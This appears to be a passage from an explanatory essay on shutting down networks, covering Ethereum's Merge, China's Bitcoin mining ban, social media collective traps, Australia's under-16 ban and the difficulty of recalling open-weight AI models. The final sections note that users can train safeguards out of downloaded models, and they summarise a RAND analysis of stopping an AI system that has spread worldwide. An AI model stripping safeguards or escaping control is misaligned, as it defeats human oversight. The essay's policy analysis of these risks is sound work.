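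The miners stood to lose a combined income of roughly 12,000 new coins a day, worth about $12 million at June 2022 prices. They owned the machines but could not control the value of the coins. If they kept the old chain going, everyone who held ether, Ethereum's currency, would have the same number of coins on both chains and could sell the old ones. Miners on the old chain would earn only old coins, so their income would depend on whether anybody wanted to keep those coins.

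Most holders had good reasons to prefer the new chain. Blockworks expected the Merge to cut the creation of new ether by as much as 90 per cent, which would dilute existing holdings less. Holders who became validators would also earn the coins that were still created. Businesses had to choose a chain too. A company that issues digital dollars, for example, keeps one real dollar for each. A split would duplicate the digital dollars but not the real ones, so the company could honour only those on one chain.

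### The difficulty bomb

Miners could not keep the old chain going just by leaving their software alone. Ethereum's software adjusted the difficulty of the guessing so that a block arrived every 13 to 15 seconds. Its developers had added a second term to the calculation, the "difficulty bomb", which doubled every 100,000 blocks, or about every two weeks at normal speed. The ordinary adjustment cancelled this term out while it was small, but after enough doublings the term would overwhelm the adjustment and blocks would take longer and longer.

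Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP-3238*, an early plan to delay the difficulty bomb, would have let the wait between blocks reach about 30 seconds in the spring of 2022. Each block paid the same reward, so miners would have earned about half as much a day. Eventually the chain would have stopped producing blocks, which developers called the Ice Age. Fortune (2022) reported that developers hoped this prospect would persuade miners to accept the Merge.

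The bomb also put pressure on the developers, because it kept growing whether or not the replacement was ready. Several times they had to get everyone to install an update that delayed it. The last delay, in June 2022, set the bomb back by 700,000 blocks, which divided its size by 128. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-5133* predicted that miners would begin to notice the bomb again around mid-September, which is when the Merge took place.

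Ethereum's code is public, so miners could remove the bomb from their own copies. But they then had to publish the altered software and persuade other people to install it. The bomb therefore prevented them from refusing by doing nothing, which is the easiest way to refuse. A network that still uses only IPv4 is under no such pressure to act.

The Merge cut Ethereum's electricity use by about 99.95 per cent, according to Ethereum's website, or by 99.99 per cent, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. A study for Consensys, a company that makes Ethereum software, estimated that consumption fell from nearly 23 million megawatt-hours a year to just over 2,600 (Consensys, *Ethereum blockchain eliminates 99.99% of its carbon footprint overnight*, 2022). The world's electricity use fell by less than Ethereum's because some miners took their machines to other cryptocurrencies.

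### The miners who refused

One group of miners deleted the bomb and kept running a mined version of Ethereum, called EthereumPoW or ETHPoW. Traders were buying and selling promises of its future coins even before the split. The price reached $58.54 on 3 September 2022, according to CoinGecko. By June 2026 it had fallen 99.6 per cent to about $0.23, and all the coins together were worth about $24 million, according to CryptoSlate's *EthereumPoW*.

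ETHPoW creates two coins every 13 seconds, so at that price its miners together earned about $3,000 a day. MiningBoard's *EthereumPoW Price* put their computing power at 1.18 trillion guesses a second, but the figure varies, and its *EthereumPoW pools* implies about 2.7 trillion. Even the higher estimate is less than half of 1 per cent of the more than 800 trillion that Ethereum had before the Merge.

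With so little computing power, the chain is also less safe. Most miners belong to pools, groups that combine their machines and share the rewards. ETHPoW's two largest pools have 68 per cent of its computing power, enough to rewrite recent payments if they worked together. This gives anyone with valuable property on the chain a reason to move it elsewhere. As property leaves, the coins become less attractive and more miners quit.

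Other miners moved to Ethereum Classic, a chain that dates from a dispute in 2016. A thief had taken tens of millions of dollars' worth of ether from an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, and most users agreed to alter the record so that the investors could get their money back. Those who thought nobody should ever alter the record stayed on the original chain, which became Ethereum Classic and still uses mining.

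On 6 September 2022, as the final preparations for the Merge began, Ethereum Classic's price rose by as much as 28 per cent to about $41, according to Fortune's *Ethereum Classic sees double digit jump as merge begins* (2022). But its miners were making only 51.6 trillion guesses a second that day. If all of Ethereum's miners had joined them and the price had stayed the same, each machine would have earned about a sixteenth of what an Ethereum Classic machine had been earning. The remaining mined coins did not bring in enough money to keep all those machines running.

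Ethereum's majority did not stop the dissenters in 2016 or 2022, and did not need to, because a few people mining an unpopular coin do no harm to anyone on the main chain. If a single remaining miner could have caused a disaster, the Merge would have failed as a shutdown.

### China bans Bitcoin mining

The Chinese government banned cryptocurrency trading and mining in 2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). China had 75.5 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power in September 2019, according to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021). ForkLog's *Study finds China stopped dominating Bitcoin mining before its ban* reports that this share had fallen below half by March 2021, before the ban. China was still by far the largest mining country.

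Bitcoin's total computing power fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, roughly China's share at the time, as Rauchs notes. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point at 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June. Analysts calculate computing power from how quickly blocks appear, so any one day's figure depends partly on luck. By 21 December the total had recovered to 194 exahashes per second, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

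Some of the miners had moved abroad. Between the end of April and the end of August 2021, the United States' share of computing power rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 per cent. These shares would have risen somewhat even if no miners had moved, because China's share disappeared. But American computing power itself grew by 63 per cent between June and August.

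Kazakhstan's mining boom was short. Its electricity supply could not cope, and by early 2022 the government was raising taxes on miners and pursuing those who had not registered. Each such crackdown makes mining slightly more profitable in other countries. By mid-2026, Kazakhstan was no longer among the ten largest mining countries (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*).

### A reward for those who stay

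Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining every 2,016 blocks to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. When miners switch off their machines, blocks arrive more slowly, and the next adjustment makes mining easier (Daodu, 2026, *Bitcoin's Mining Difficulty Is Set for a 6.4% Drop*).

Suppose that 38 per cent of the computing power vanishes just after a reset. The remaining miners gain nothing at first, since their machines find blocks at the same rate as before. Blocks now arrive every 16 minutes, so the next reset comes after about 23 days instead of 14. The difficulty then falls by 38 per cent, blocks again arrive every ten minutes, and the remaining miners share the whole reward. In general, if a fraction q of the computing power quits, the revenue of each remaining machine is multiplied by

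1/(1 − q),

which is 1.61 in this case.

Profit rises faster than revenue because the electricity bill stays the same. Suppose a machine earns $100 a day and uses $80 worth of electricity. After the others quit, it earns $161 a day, and its daily profit rises from $20 to $81. Suppose also that its owner is in China, could sell it abroad for $5,000, and would lose it if the police found it. Before the others quit, running it for another day is worthwhile only if the chance of losing it that day is below 0.4 per cent. Afterwards, that limit rises to 1.6 per cent. Disobeying the ban therefore becomes more profitable as more miners obey it, as with the lone defector in the ten-party model.

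The price of bitcoin roughly doubled between late June and November 2021, which also contributed to the recovery. But the difficulty adjustment works even when the price is falling. In June 2026, after low prices had driven out many miners, the difficulty fell by 10.1 per cent, which raised the bitcoin earnings of each remaining machine by about 11 per cent.

But the adjustment could come too late if enough miners stopped at once. If 99 per cent of the computing power stopped just after a reset, blocks would arrive every 1,000 minutes, and the next reset would be nearly four years away. Users would have to agree on emergency software to lower the difficulty, and many might sell their coins first. China controlled less than half of the mining, so payments slowed for a few weeks and then the network recovered.

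### Miners in disguise

The centre's figures showed no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 22.3 per cent of the world total there in September. Nobody could have built that much secret capacity in a month, so the centre concluded that many miners had probably never stopped.

The centre relied on data from four mining pools, which reported where their members appeared to be connecting from. A miner can hide its location by connecting through a server in another country. The data placed 3 per cent of the world's mining in Germany and 2 per cent in Ireland, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either. But using a distant server costs a miner money, because the delay can make a new block arrive too late to count. Once Chinese miners felt safer, they therefore had a reason to switch to servers nearer home, and their location showed up in the data again.

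The worldwide fall in June is much harder to fake, because it is calculated from the blocks themselves. So a large number of machines did stop, and an unknown number kept running behind foreign addresses. The centre noted that underground miners also used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites to avoid attention.

More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. It infers miners' locations from pool data, machine sales and the software installed on the machines, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in late 2025, behind the United States and Russia.

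| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin's computing power | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Rauchs |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

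The method changed after 2022, so it is risky to read much into the drop from 21 to 14 per cent. Another data company, CryptoQuant, put the share at 15 to 20 per cent in November 2025, according to Channels TV. Sales of mining machines are separate evidence of a revival. Spirkovski reports in *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* that the manufacturer Canaan made 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024.

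The network has also grown so much that China's 12.2 per cent share in 2026 represents a lot of mining, despite the ban. It amounts to about 115 exahashes per second, nearly as much as the whole world had in August 2021. This does not mean that China has as many machines as the world had then, because newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity.

The ban ended China's dominance of the industry, and Philpot attributes part of the latest decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, a region with cheap power. That might satisfy a government that mainly wanted to save its own electricity. But the ban failed to stop Bitcoin mining, and it may have made the pollution worse. The Cambridge centre cites research suggesting that Bitcoin's environmental footprint grew after the miners left China.

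Sometimes a government defects from its own ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet the country's mining computing power rose by about a fifth between March and June. According to Philpot, this is because the state does most of the country's mining, using power that the grid cannot deliver to anyone else, and enforces the ban against private miners.

Bitcoin mining shrank in the first half of 2026, mainly because it paid badly. Bitcoin's price had halved since October 2025, and by the middle of the year computing power was about 12 per cent below its peak. Some companies also found a better use for their electricity. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other heavy computing. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) reports that computing power was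 back near 1,100 exahashes per second by late October, but Daodu put it at about 963 on 9 November.

### Who controlled the reward

Ethereum's code penalized miners who stayed on the old chain, while Bitcoin's code rewarded miners who stayed after others had quit. ETHPoW is evidence that the code alone did not decide both outcomes. Its miners removed the difficulty bomb, and their chain also has a difficulty adjustment, so those who remained got a larger share of the coins whenever somebody left. This did not help them much because the coins had become almost worthless.

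Ethereum's holders could make mining unprofitable because they decided which coins to keep. China could seize machines and cut off electricity, but people in other countries kept buying bitcoin, and their money paid for the mining that replaced China's. Cutting demand for the coins could have stopped the mining, but China did not control that demand. When Anthropic switched off Fable, by contrast, nobody else was running a copy that could earn more as a result.

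Ethereum's miners did not really consent to the Merge. The people who chose it mostly gained from it, and they paid the miners no compensation. For users, the Merge was more an upgrade than a halt, since they could make the same payments the next day. They gave up as little as the owners of the ARPANET's hosts had. But the Merge did halt mining, and the miners could not prevent it because the users no longer needed them.

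Bitcoin's holders could in principle agree to a similar change, but many of them think mining makes the currency trustworthy. A government that wanted to end mining against their wishes would have to make the coins less worth owning. China banned trading as well as mining, but could enforce the bans only on people within its reach. To lower the price permanently, it would have needed the other large economies to close their exchanges too.

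## Social media: users who would leave if everyone left

Most bitcoin owners want the network to continue, but many TikTok and Instagram users say they would prefer a world without those platforms. They stay because the people they know are there. If they mean what they say and all left together, a network could close with its users' consent. Four economists tested this with American students. In December 2025, Australia tried to move a whole age group off social media at once by banning accounts for children under 16.

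### What students wanted for leaving

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues recruited students in the summer of 2023 through College Pulse, a student survey company. The final samples included 371 TikTok users, 336 students who did not use TikTok, 235 Instagram users and 25 students who did not use Instagram. The students came from hundreds of universities, and about two-thirds were women.

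The researchers first asked each student how much money they would want to deactivate the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They offered a choice between keeping the account and leaving for a stated sum, then raised or lowered the sum after each answer until they knew the student's price to within $20. To encourage honest answers, a computer would draw an offer at random, and a student selected for the study would receive that offer if it was above their price. Naming a higher price could not raise the payment and might make the student miss an offer they would have accepted. The researchers said they would check profiles and ask for screenshots to confirm that people had left.

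The researchers then described a larger shutdown, which would go ahead at any university where more than two-thirds of the students signed up. Their second question was how much money a user would want in return for leaving if the researchers had offered to pay all the other participants to leave too.

For the third question, each student chose whether all the participants at their university, themselves included, would leave the app for four weeks. One student would be picked at random, and that student's choice would apply to everyone. The others would receive just enough money to make up for leaving. Students who wanted the shutdown then chose between it and various sums of money for keeping the app on. Anyone who turned down $40 was in effect paying $40 for the shutdown.

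| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users wanted if the others had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Users who chose the shutdown without payment | 60% | 46% |
| Users who would prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |
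| All participants who would prefer a world without the app | 57% | 58% |

The Instagram result is the weaker of the two. Fewer than half of Instagram users chose the shutdown, and the median user would have wanted $10 to accept it, so the average reflects strong feelings among a minority. TikTok users liked the idea of a four-week break more than a world without TikTok, perhaps because they would get their accounts back afterwards.

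### Why the usual estimate misses this

Let U be the value a person gets from using an app, and N the value they would get from not using it while others do. Both are measured against a world where nobody has the app. Economists usually estimate a product's benefit to a user as U − N, the payment that would persuade the person to give it up. If non-users lose nothing, N is zero and the estimate equals U. But if non-users feel left out, N is negative, and the estimate counts avoiding that loss as a benefit of the product.

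For TikTok, U − N averages $55 and U averages −$24, so N must average about −$79. Compared with a campus where TikTok doesn't exist, the average user is $24 worse off using it and would be $79 worse off as the only person without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product they would rather did not exist.

The researchers also asked users who preferred a world without the app why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent of these users for Instagram and 40 per cent for TikTok. But about a third said it would not bother them much if they alone left. That fits poorly with the sums users had demanded, though people may find it easier to say they would not mind leaving than to leave.

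To check whether students simply disliked phones or technology companies, the researchers put the same questions to 272 users of map apps. These students wanted to be paid to accept a campus without the apps, and only 5 per cent preferred a world without them. A person who navigates by paper map loses little when a friend uses Google Maps.

A company that profits from a trap can attract users by making things worse for people who don't use its product. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy paper by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), notes that TikTok hides comments, and X hides full threads, from people without accounts. It suggests that regulators look at such features first.

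### Would they stay away?

The ten-party model treated social media as an assurance game, in which each user is willing to leave once enough others have. The students' answers fit a prisoner's dilemma better. The table compares four outcomes for the average user with the present, in which nobody leaves.

| Outcome | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The others leave and this user stays | +$63 | +$43 |
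| Everyone leaves | +$24 | +$6 |
| Nobody leaves | $0 | $0 |
| This user leaves alone | −$55 | −$47 |

The researchers did not ask about the first outcome, but its value can be calculated from the other answers. A shutdown of TikTok is worth $24 to the average user, who would want to be paid another $39 to stay off it while the others are off, so the first outcome is worth $63. The average user therefore does better by staying on TikTok whatever the others do, even though all of them would gain by leaving together.

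Some users would leave readily, which averages don't show. Only 8 per cent of TikTok users would have left alone without payment, but 28 per cent would have if the others had been asked to leave too. For Instagram, the share rose from 14 to 31 per cent. Organising a joint exit therefore helps, but most users would still have wanted to be paid.

One reason is that a university is only a small part of TikTok or Instagram. Students estimated that 60 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow students. Suppose all these friends were at the same university, two-thirds of its students signed up, and 90 per cent of those kept to the agreement, as the researchers told participants to expect. Only about 36 per cent of a student's mutual friends would have left. Anyone who stayed would still have had plenty to look at and could have told those who had left about it afterwards.

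If everyone else left, the last user would have nobody to talk to, so the choice would again be an assurance game. Leaving can therefore be an assurance game for the whole network but a prisoner's dilemma for any one group within it. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the experiment, argues that people could eliminate the loss through "coordinated exit". Bursztyn and colleagues, however, warned that a way of coordinating might not be enough on its own.

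### How far to trust the amounts

No campus shutdown took place, because no university reached the required two-thirds. Students' choices about it therefore had no consequences for them, although they did not know that when they answered. On average, participants in the Instagram study thought there was a 45 per cent chance of recruiting enough people, and those who thought it more likely were no less keen on the shutdown. The researchers conceded that their instructions came close to deception.

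The participants were also self-selected, since only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to join a study that might require them to leave the app. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent still preferred a world without it, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. The trap is therefore probably less common among students in general than among the participants, but it is not rare.

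Users could not answer the first two questions by saying they would pay to leave, whereas on the third they could report payments of $200 or more, which might have produced some of the gap between the answers. The researchers therefore recalculated the first result as if everyone who wanted no payment had valued their account at −$210. The averages fell to $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram but stayed positive, so the different scales don't explain why users would want payment to leave by themselves but would pay for everyone to leave.

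The experiment also lasted only four weeks, in summer, which is too short to show whether people would drift back. People who would enjoy a month's break may not want to give up an app for years. Students don't represent everyone, either. In their 2026 paper, Bursztyn and colleagues accept that older adults may worry less about missing out, and they doubt that a broad ban for adults makes sense. Some of them have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

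Addiction, like fear of missing out, could explain why people keep using apps they wish did not exist. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap* (2026) reports an estimate by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that addiction causes about a third of social media use. A person can have both problems. Someone who is addicted may benefit from help to quit alone, but someone who fears missing out needs their friends to quit as well.

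*Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a ban on TikTok with one person's decision to leave it. Other social apps gained more value under the ban, presumably because a person's friends would also be looking for somewhere else to meet. A ban on one network may therefore send its users to another, where they could again end up staying only because everyone else does.

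### Australia orders the platforms to act

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considered that the law covered ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) explains that children who keep their accounts face no penalty, and neither do their parents. Under the law, children may still view whatever a platform shows to people without an account.

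Ten platforms can keep under-16s in Australia off social media, which millions of families would struggle to agree to do. At first the platforms seemed to be doing so. They removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. They had removed another 310,000 by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact* (2026).

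A platform that strictly enforces Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s loses users, possibly to a less strict competitor. The agency that ran the ARPANET had no such reason to be lenient. eSafety (2026) reported in March that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had accounts, had opened new ones or had passed the platforms' age checks. It was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year.

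In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she expected to take all five platforms to court and that the Commissioner was still preparing the case. By then the government had doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million (about US$76 million) and given the Commissioner power to demand documents and question current and former employees, according to 凤凰网's *澳大利亚准备起诉脸书、TikTok等五大平台，指控其违反未成年人社交媒体禁令* (2026), a Chinese report of Wells' interview with Bloomberg. The law also faced legal challenges, with hearings due in November, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). A platform that did little in December 2025 had therefore gone at least ten months without a fine.

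### Most of the children stayed

eSafety surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the ban and again about three months after it began.

| Share of children who... | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
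| said most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| said children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but most of those who lost their accounts kept using the platforms. Of all the children surveyed, 13 per cent had an account before the ban but not after it. This group included 10 per cent of the sample who still used a restricted platform without their own account, and only 3 per cent, about two dozen children, who had stopped using the platforms altogether. Another 5 per cent of the sample had an account after the ban but not before it.

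These figures are compatible with the removal of 4.7 million accounts, because one child can have several. About 35 per cent of the children with accounts said a platform had closed one, but only about a quarter had no accounts three months later.

Evasion explains less of this than one might expect. Half of the children who still had accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said that a platform's check had got their age wrong. More than a third had an account that gave their age as 16 or over. Only 8.5 per cent said they had opened a new account after losing one, and about 11 per cent had help from their parents. eSafety suggests that few children needed to make much effort to stay. If the platforms start checking properly, more children may try to get around the checks, so the low figures are weak evidence of how a stricter ban would fare.

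Independent surveys agree that most Australian children under 16 still use social media despite the ban. A university study published in June found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*. The research company Pureprofile found that 78 per cent still used social media and that only 31 per cent had ever had their face scanned to check their age, according to AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). These figures understate compliance because they include children who watch without an account, which the law allows. The fall in the number of accounts is a fairer measure, but it is still small.

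The government has defended the ban by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Teenagers break that law too, and few people would repeal it for that reason. But an app gets less interesting as a teenager's friends leave it, while a can of beer has the same effect however many classmates obey the law. A social media ban could therefore achieve more than a drinking age if most children left, and may achieve less while most of them stay.

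### Leaving before your friends do

After the ban, children's beliefs changed more than their behaviour. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while use of the restricted platforms fell by only about four. The share who thought children without it were missing out fell by seven points. Parents also felt less pressure to allow what other parents allowed. The same pressures kept the American students on TikTok and Instagram, so the ban may have made it slightly easier to leave.

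Part of the change in beliefs may come from children hiding their social media use. Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23 to 33 per cent. If classmates also see less of this use, the fear of missing out could fade even though children use the apps nearly as much as before. That might help the ban in the long run, but children who hide their use may be less willing to ask for help when something goes wrong online.

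Some children also seem to have moved to other services. Daily use of messaging services rose (see the table), and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 17 to 22 per cent. Both changes fit the finding that other apps become more attractive when people leave a network together. eSafety cautions that children's tastes change anyway, and the survey had no comparison group without a ban.

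About 70 per cent of the children who had accounts before the ban still had one three months later, so a child who lost an account would have left behind most of the friends who used the restricted platforms. That is closer to the first question the American students were asked, about leaving alone, than to the third, about everyone leaving. The average student wanted $55 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave.

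Australian children may not feel the same way as those students. Nearly two-thirds said the ban had not affected them, and eSafety has not yet asked whether they support it. A small proportion said they found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, as one would expect of people who had left before their friends. Others said they felt less pressure to be on social media.

Stricter age checks would bring the ban closer to a collective exit, and each account they removed would give the remaining children less reason to stay. But even perfect checks would leave everyone aged 16 and over on the network, including older siblings, friends in the year above and most of the people whose videos children watch. Similarly, when the American students imagined their university leaving TikTok, people elsewhere would still have been on it, and the students wanted to be paid $39 on average to leave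 too.

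## AI models that anyone can download and run

Australia could order ten companies to close children's accounts because those companies ran the accounts on their own machines. A developer gives up that kind of control when it releases an open-weight model, which is a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are published. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting the developer.

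Developers usually publish a model's files on Hugging Face, a hosting company. Other companies copy them and rent out access to the model, while some businesses and individuals run it on their own machines. People also train the model further and publish the result under a new name. The developer can delete its own page, but it has no complete list of who holds copies and no connection to the machines that run them.

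### Stable Diffusion 1.5 loses its page

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, turns written descriptions into pictures and runs on a home computer with a good graphics card. Runway published it on Hugging Face under a licence that let people copy and share it. Another company, Stability AI, soon asked Hugging Face to remove it. In the discussion *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the ownership as disputed and said it was waiting for a formal legal request, but left the files up. An old copy of RunwayML's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* shows that the page eventually collected about 11,100 "likes".

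Runway took down its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion v1.5 in August 2024, and software that fetched the model from that address stopped working. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai advised other users to switch to another copy. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked for help with a training project that the missing page had interrupted, and somebody replied with the address of another Hugging Face page that had the same content. ZXC172 had also uploaded an archival copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, although the model was by then several generations out of date. The internet company Cloudflare also lists a version that its customers can run, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-img2img*, with Runway's name still in the address.

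After the takedown, most users only had to change the address they got the model from. Nothing suggests that Runway tried to get the other copies back, so the case doesn't show how well a determined recall would work. Such a recall would require Hugging Face to delete the duplicates, Cloudflare and other hosts to stop offering the model, and everyone who had downloaded it, in every country, to erase it and any versions they had trained from it.

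Suppose each holder of a model has a 99 per cent chance of obeying a recall, independently of the others. With ten holders, the chance that all obey is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. With 1,000, it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten holders keep their copies. Any one of them could upload the model again the same day. This would do little harm if the model were Stable Diffusion 1.5, a somewhat dated image generator, but a single remaining copy of a dangerous model could be enough to cause serious harm.

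### Three to seven months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and a closed model had first matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

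Other measures give a longer lag than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that the models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at skills useful for attacking and defending computers.

| What the researchers compared | Open-weight model | How far behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
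| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | Open models as a group | about 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that AI companies may have had stronger ones in private for some time. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. In a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

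Even so, open-weight models trail closed ones by less time than governments usually need to reach an agreement. In June the US government had Claude Fable 5 switched off within hours. Less than five months later, on 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more capable than Fable 5 by Raschka's measure. The order concerned cyberattacks, where open-weight models are further behind, but if Barry's estimate of the lag holds, they will match Fable 5 there too around the end of the year. A government that wants to keep a new ability from becoming widely available therefore has perhaps three to seven months to act after the first closed model with that ability appears.

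### Easy to store, expensive to run

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. The compressed model fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running it at a useful speed is much harder, because the machine has to hold the parameters in fast memory. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes would hold about 2 per cent of them, so loading the model would take 44 such cards. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, put the minimum cost of running Kimi K3, its predecessor of the same size, at 2 million yuan, or nearly $300,000.

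Most people who use such a model therefore rent access from a company with a data centre. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March.

Ordering hosts to drop a model would only partly stop its use. The US government could order American hosts such as Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean to stop offering a model, much as it ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable. All three supported Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published its weights. But Huawei announced the same day that its own AI chips could run the model, and the US government has no authority over Chinese data centres that use those chips. Even if every host stopped offering the model, people would still have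 copies on their hard drives, and anyone with a copy could wait a year and then rent machines in a country that had not joined the halt.

Data centres also become a weaker chokepoint for any given model as computers improve. Stable Diffusion 1.5 never needed a data centre to run, and Mozilla describes a model for diagnosing diseased cassava plants that fits on a farmer's phone. Limits on data centres would therefore work best against the newest and largest models, and would have to last longer than it takes for cheaper machines to become able to run them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, add that danger signs are harder to spot in open models, because people can use and modify them with little oversight.

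### What people gain from open weights

The cassava model works in places with no phone signal. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A public consortium in Switzerland has published a national model with its data and training code. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes of such projects, "They own it, and that is the whole idea." No company can raise the price of these models, change them or withdraw them. When Anthropic switched off Fable, its customers abroad lost the model because of an American security dispute that did not involve them. A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would not have been affected.

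Companies that publish their models' weights also benefit. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it did not have enough computers to serve them. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could run the model on their machines and spread it far beyond Moonshot's customers. Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

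The release set off a debate in the United States about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights too early. By 28 July, 133 organisations had signed it, and 张 noted that Anthropic was conspicuously missing. Many of the signatories sell chips or rent out computers, so they profit when others give models away. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban and decided against it.

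A defender of openness can also argue that the lag works as a trial period. By the time people can download a model of a given ability, the public has been using closed models at that level for months, so serious dangers should have started to appear. This argument is fair for accidents and ordinary misuse but weaker for deliberate misuse. The closed models had safeguards and a company watching for suspicious requests, while anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away and use the model unobserved. A developer can also reverse a decision to keep a model closed, but it can't take back weights it has published.

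### RAND's search for an off switch

In his paper for RAND, Vermeer assumes a far worse situation than any discussed so far, in which an AI system has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. He assesses how well the three options mentioned at the start (electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools) would work if the United States tried them alone.

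The electromagnetic pulses would come from nuclear weapons exploding in space, and a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of them. Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy, because buildings shield the machines inside, and data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulses might do more damage to power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concluded that this may not be a viable option.

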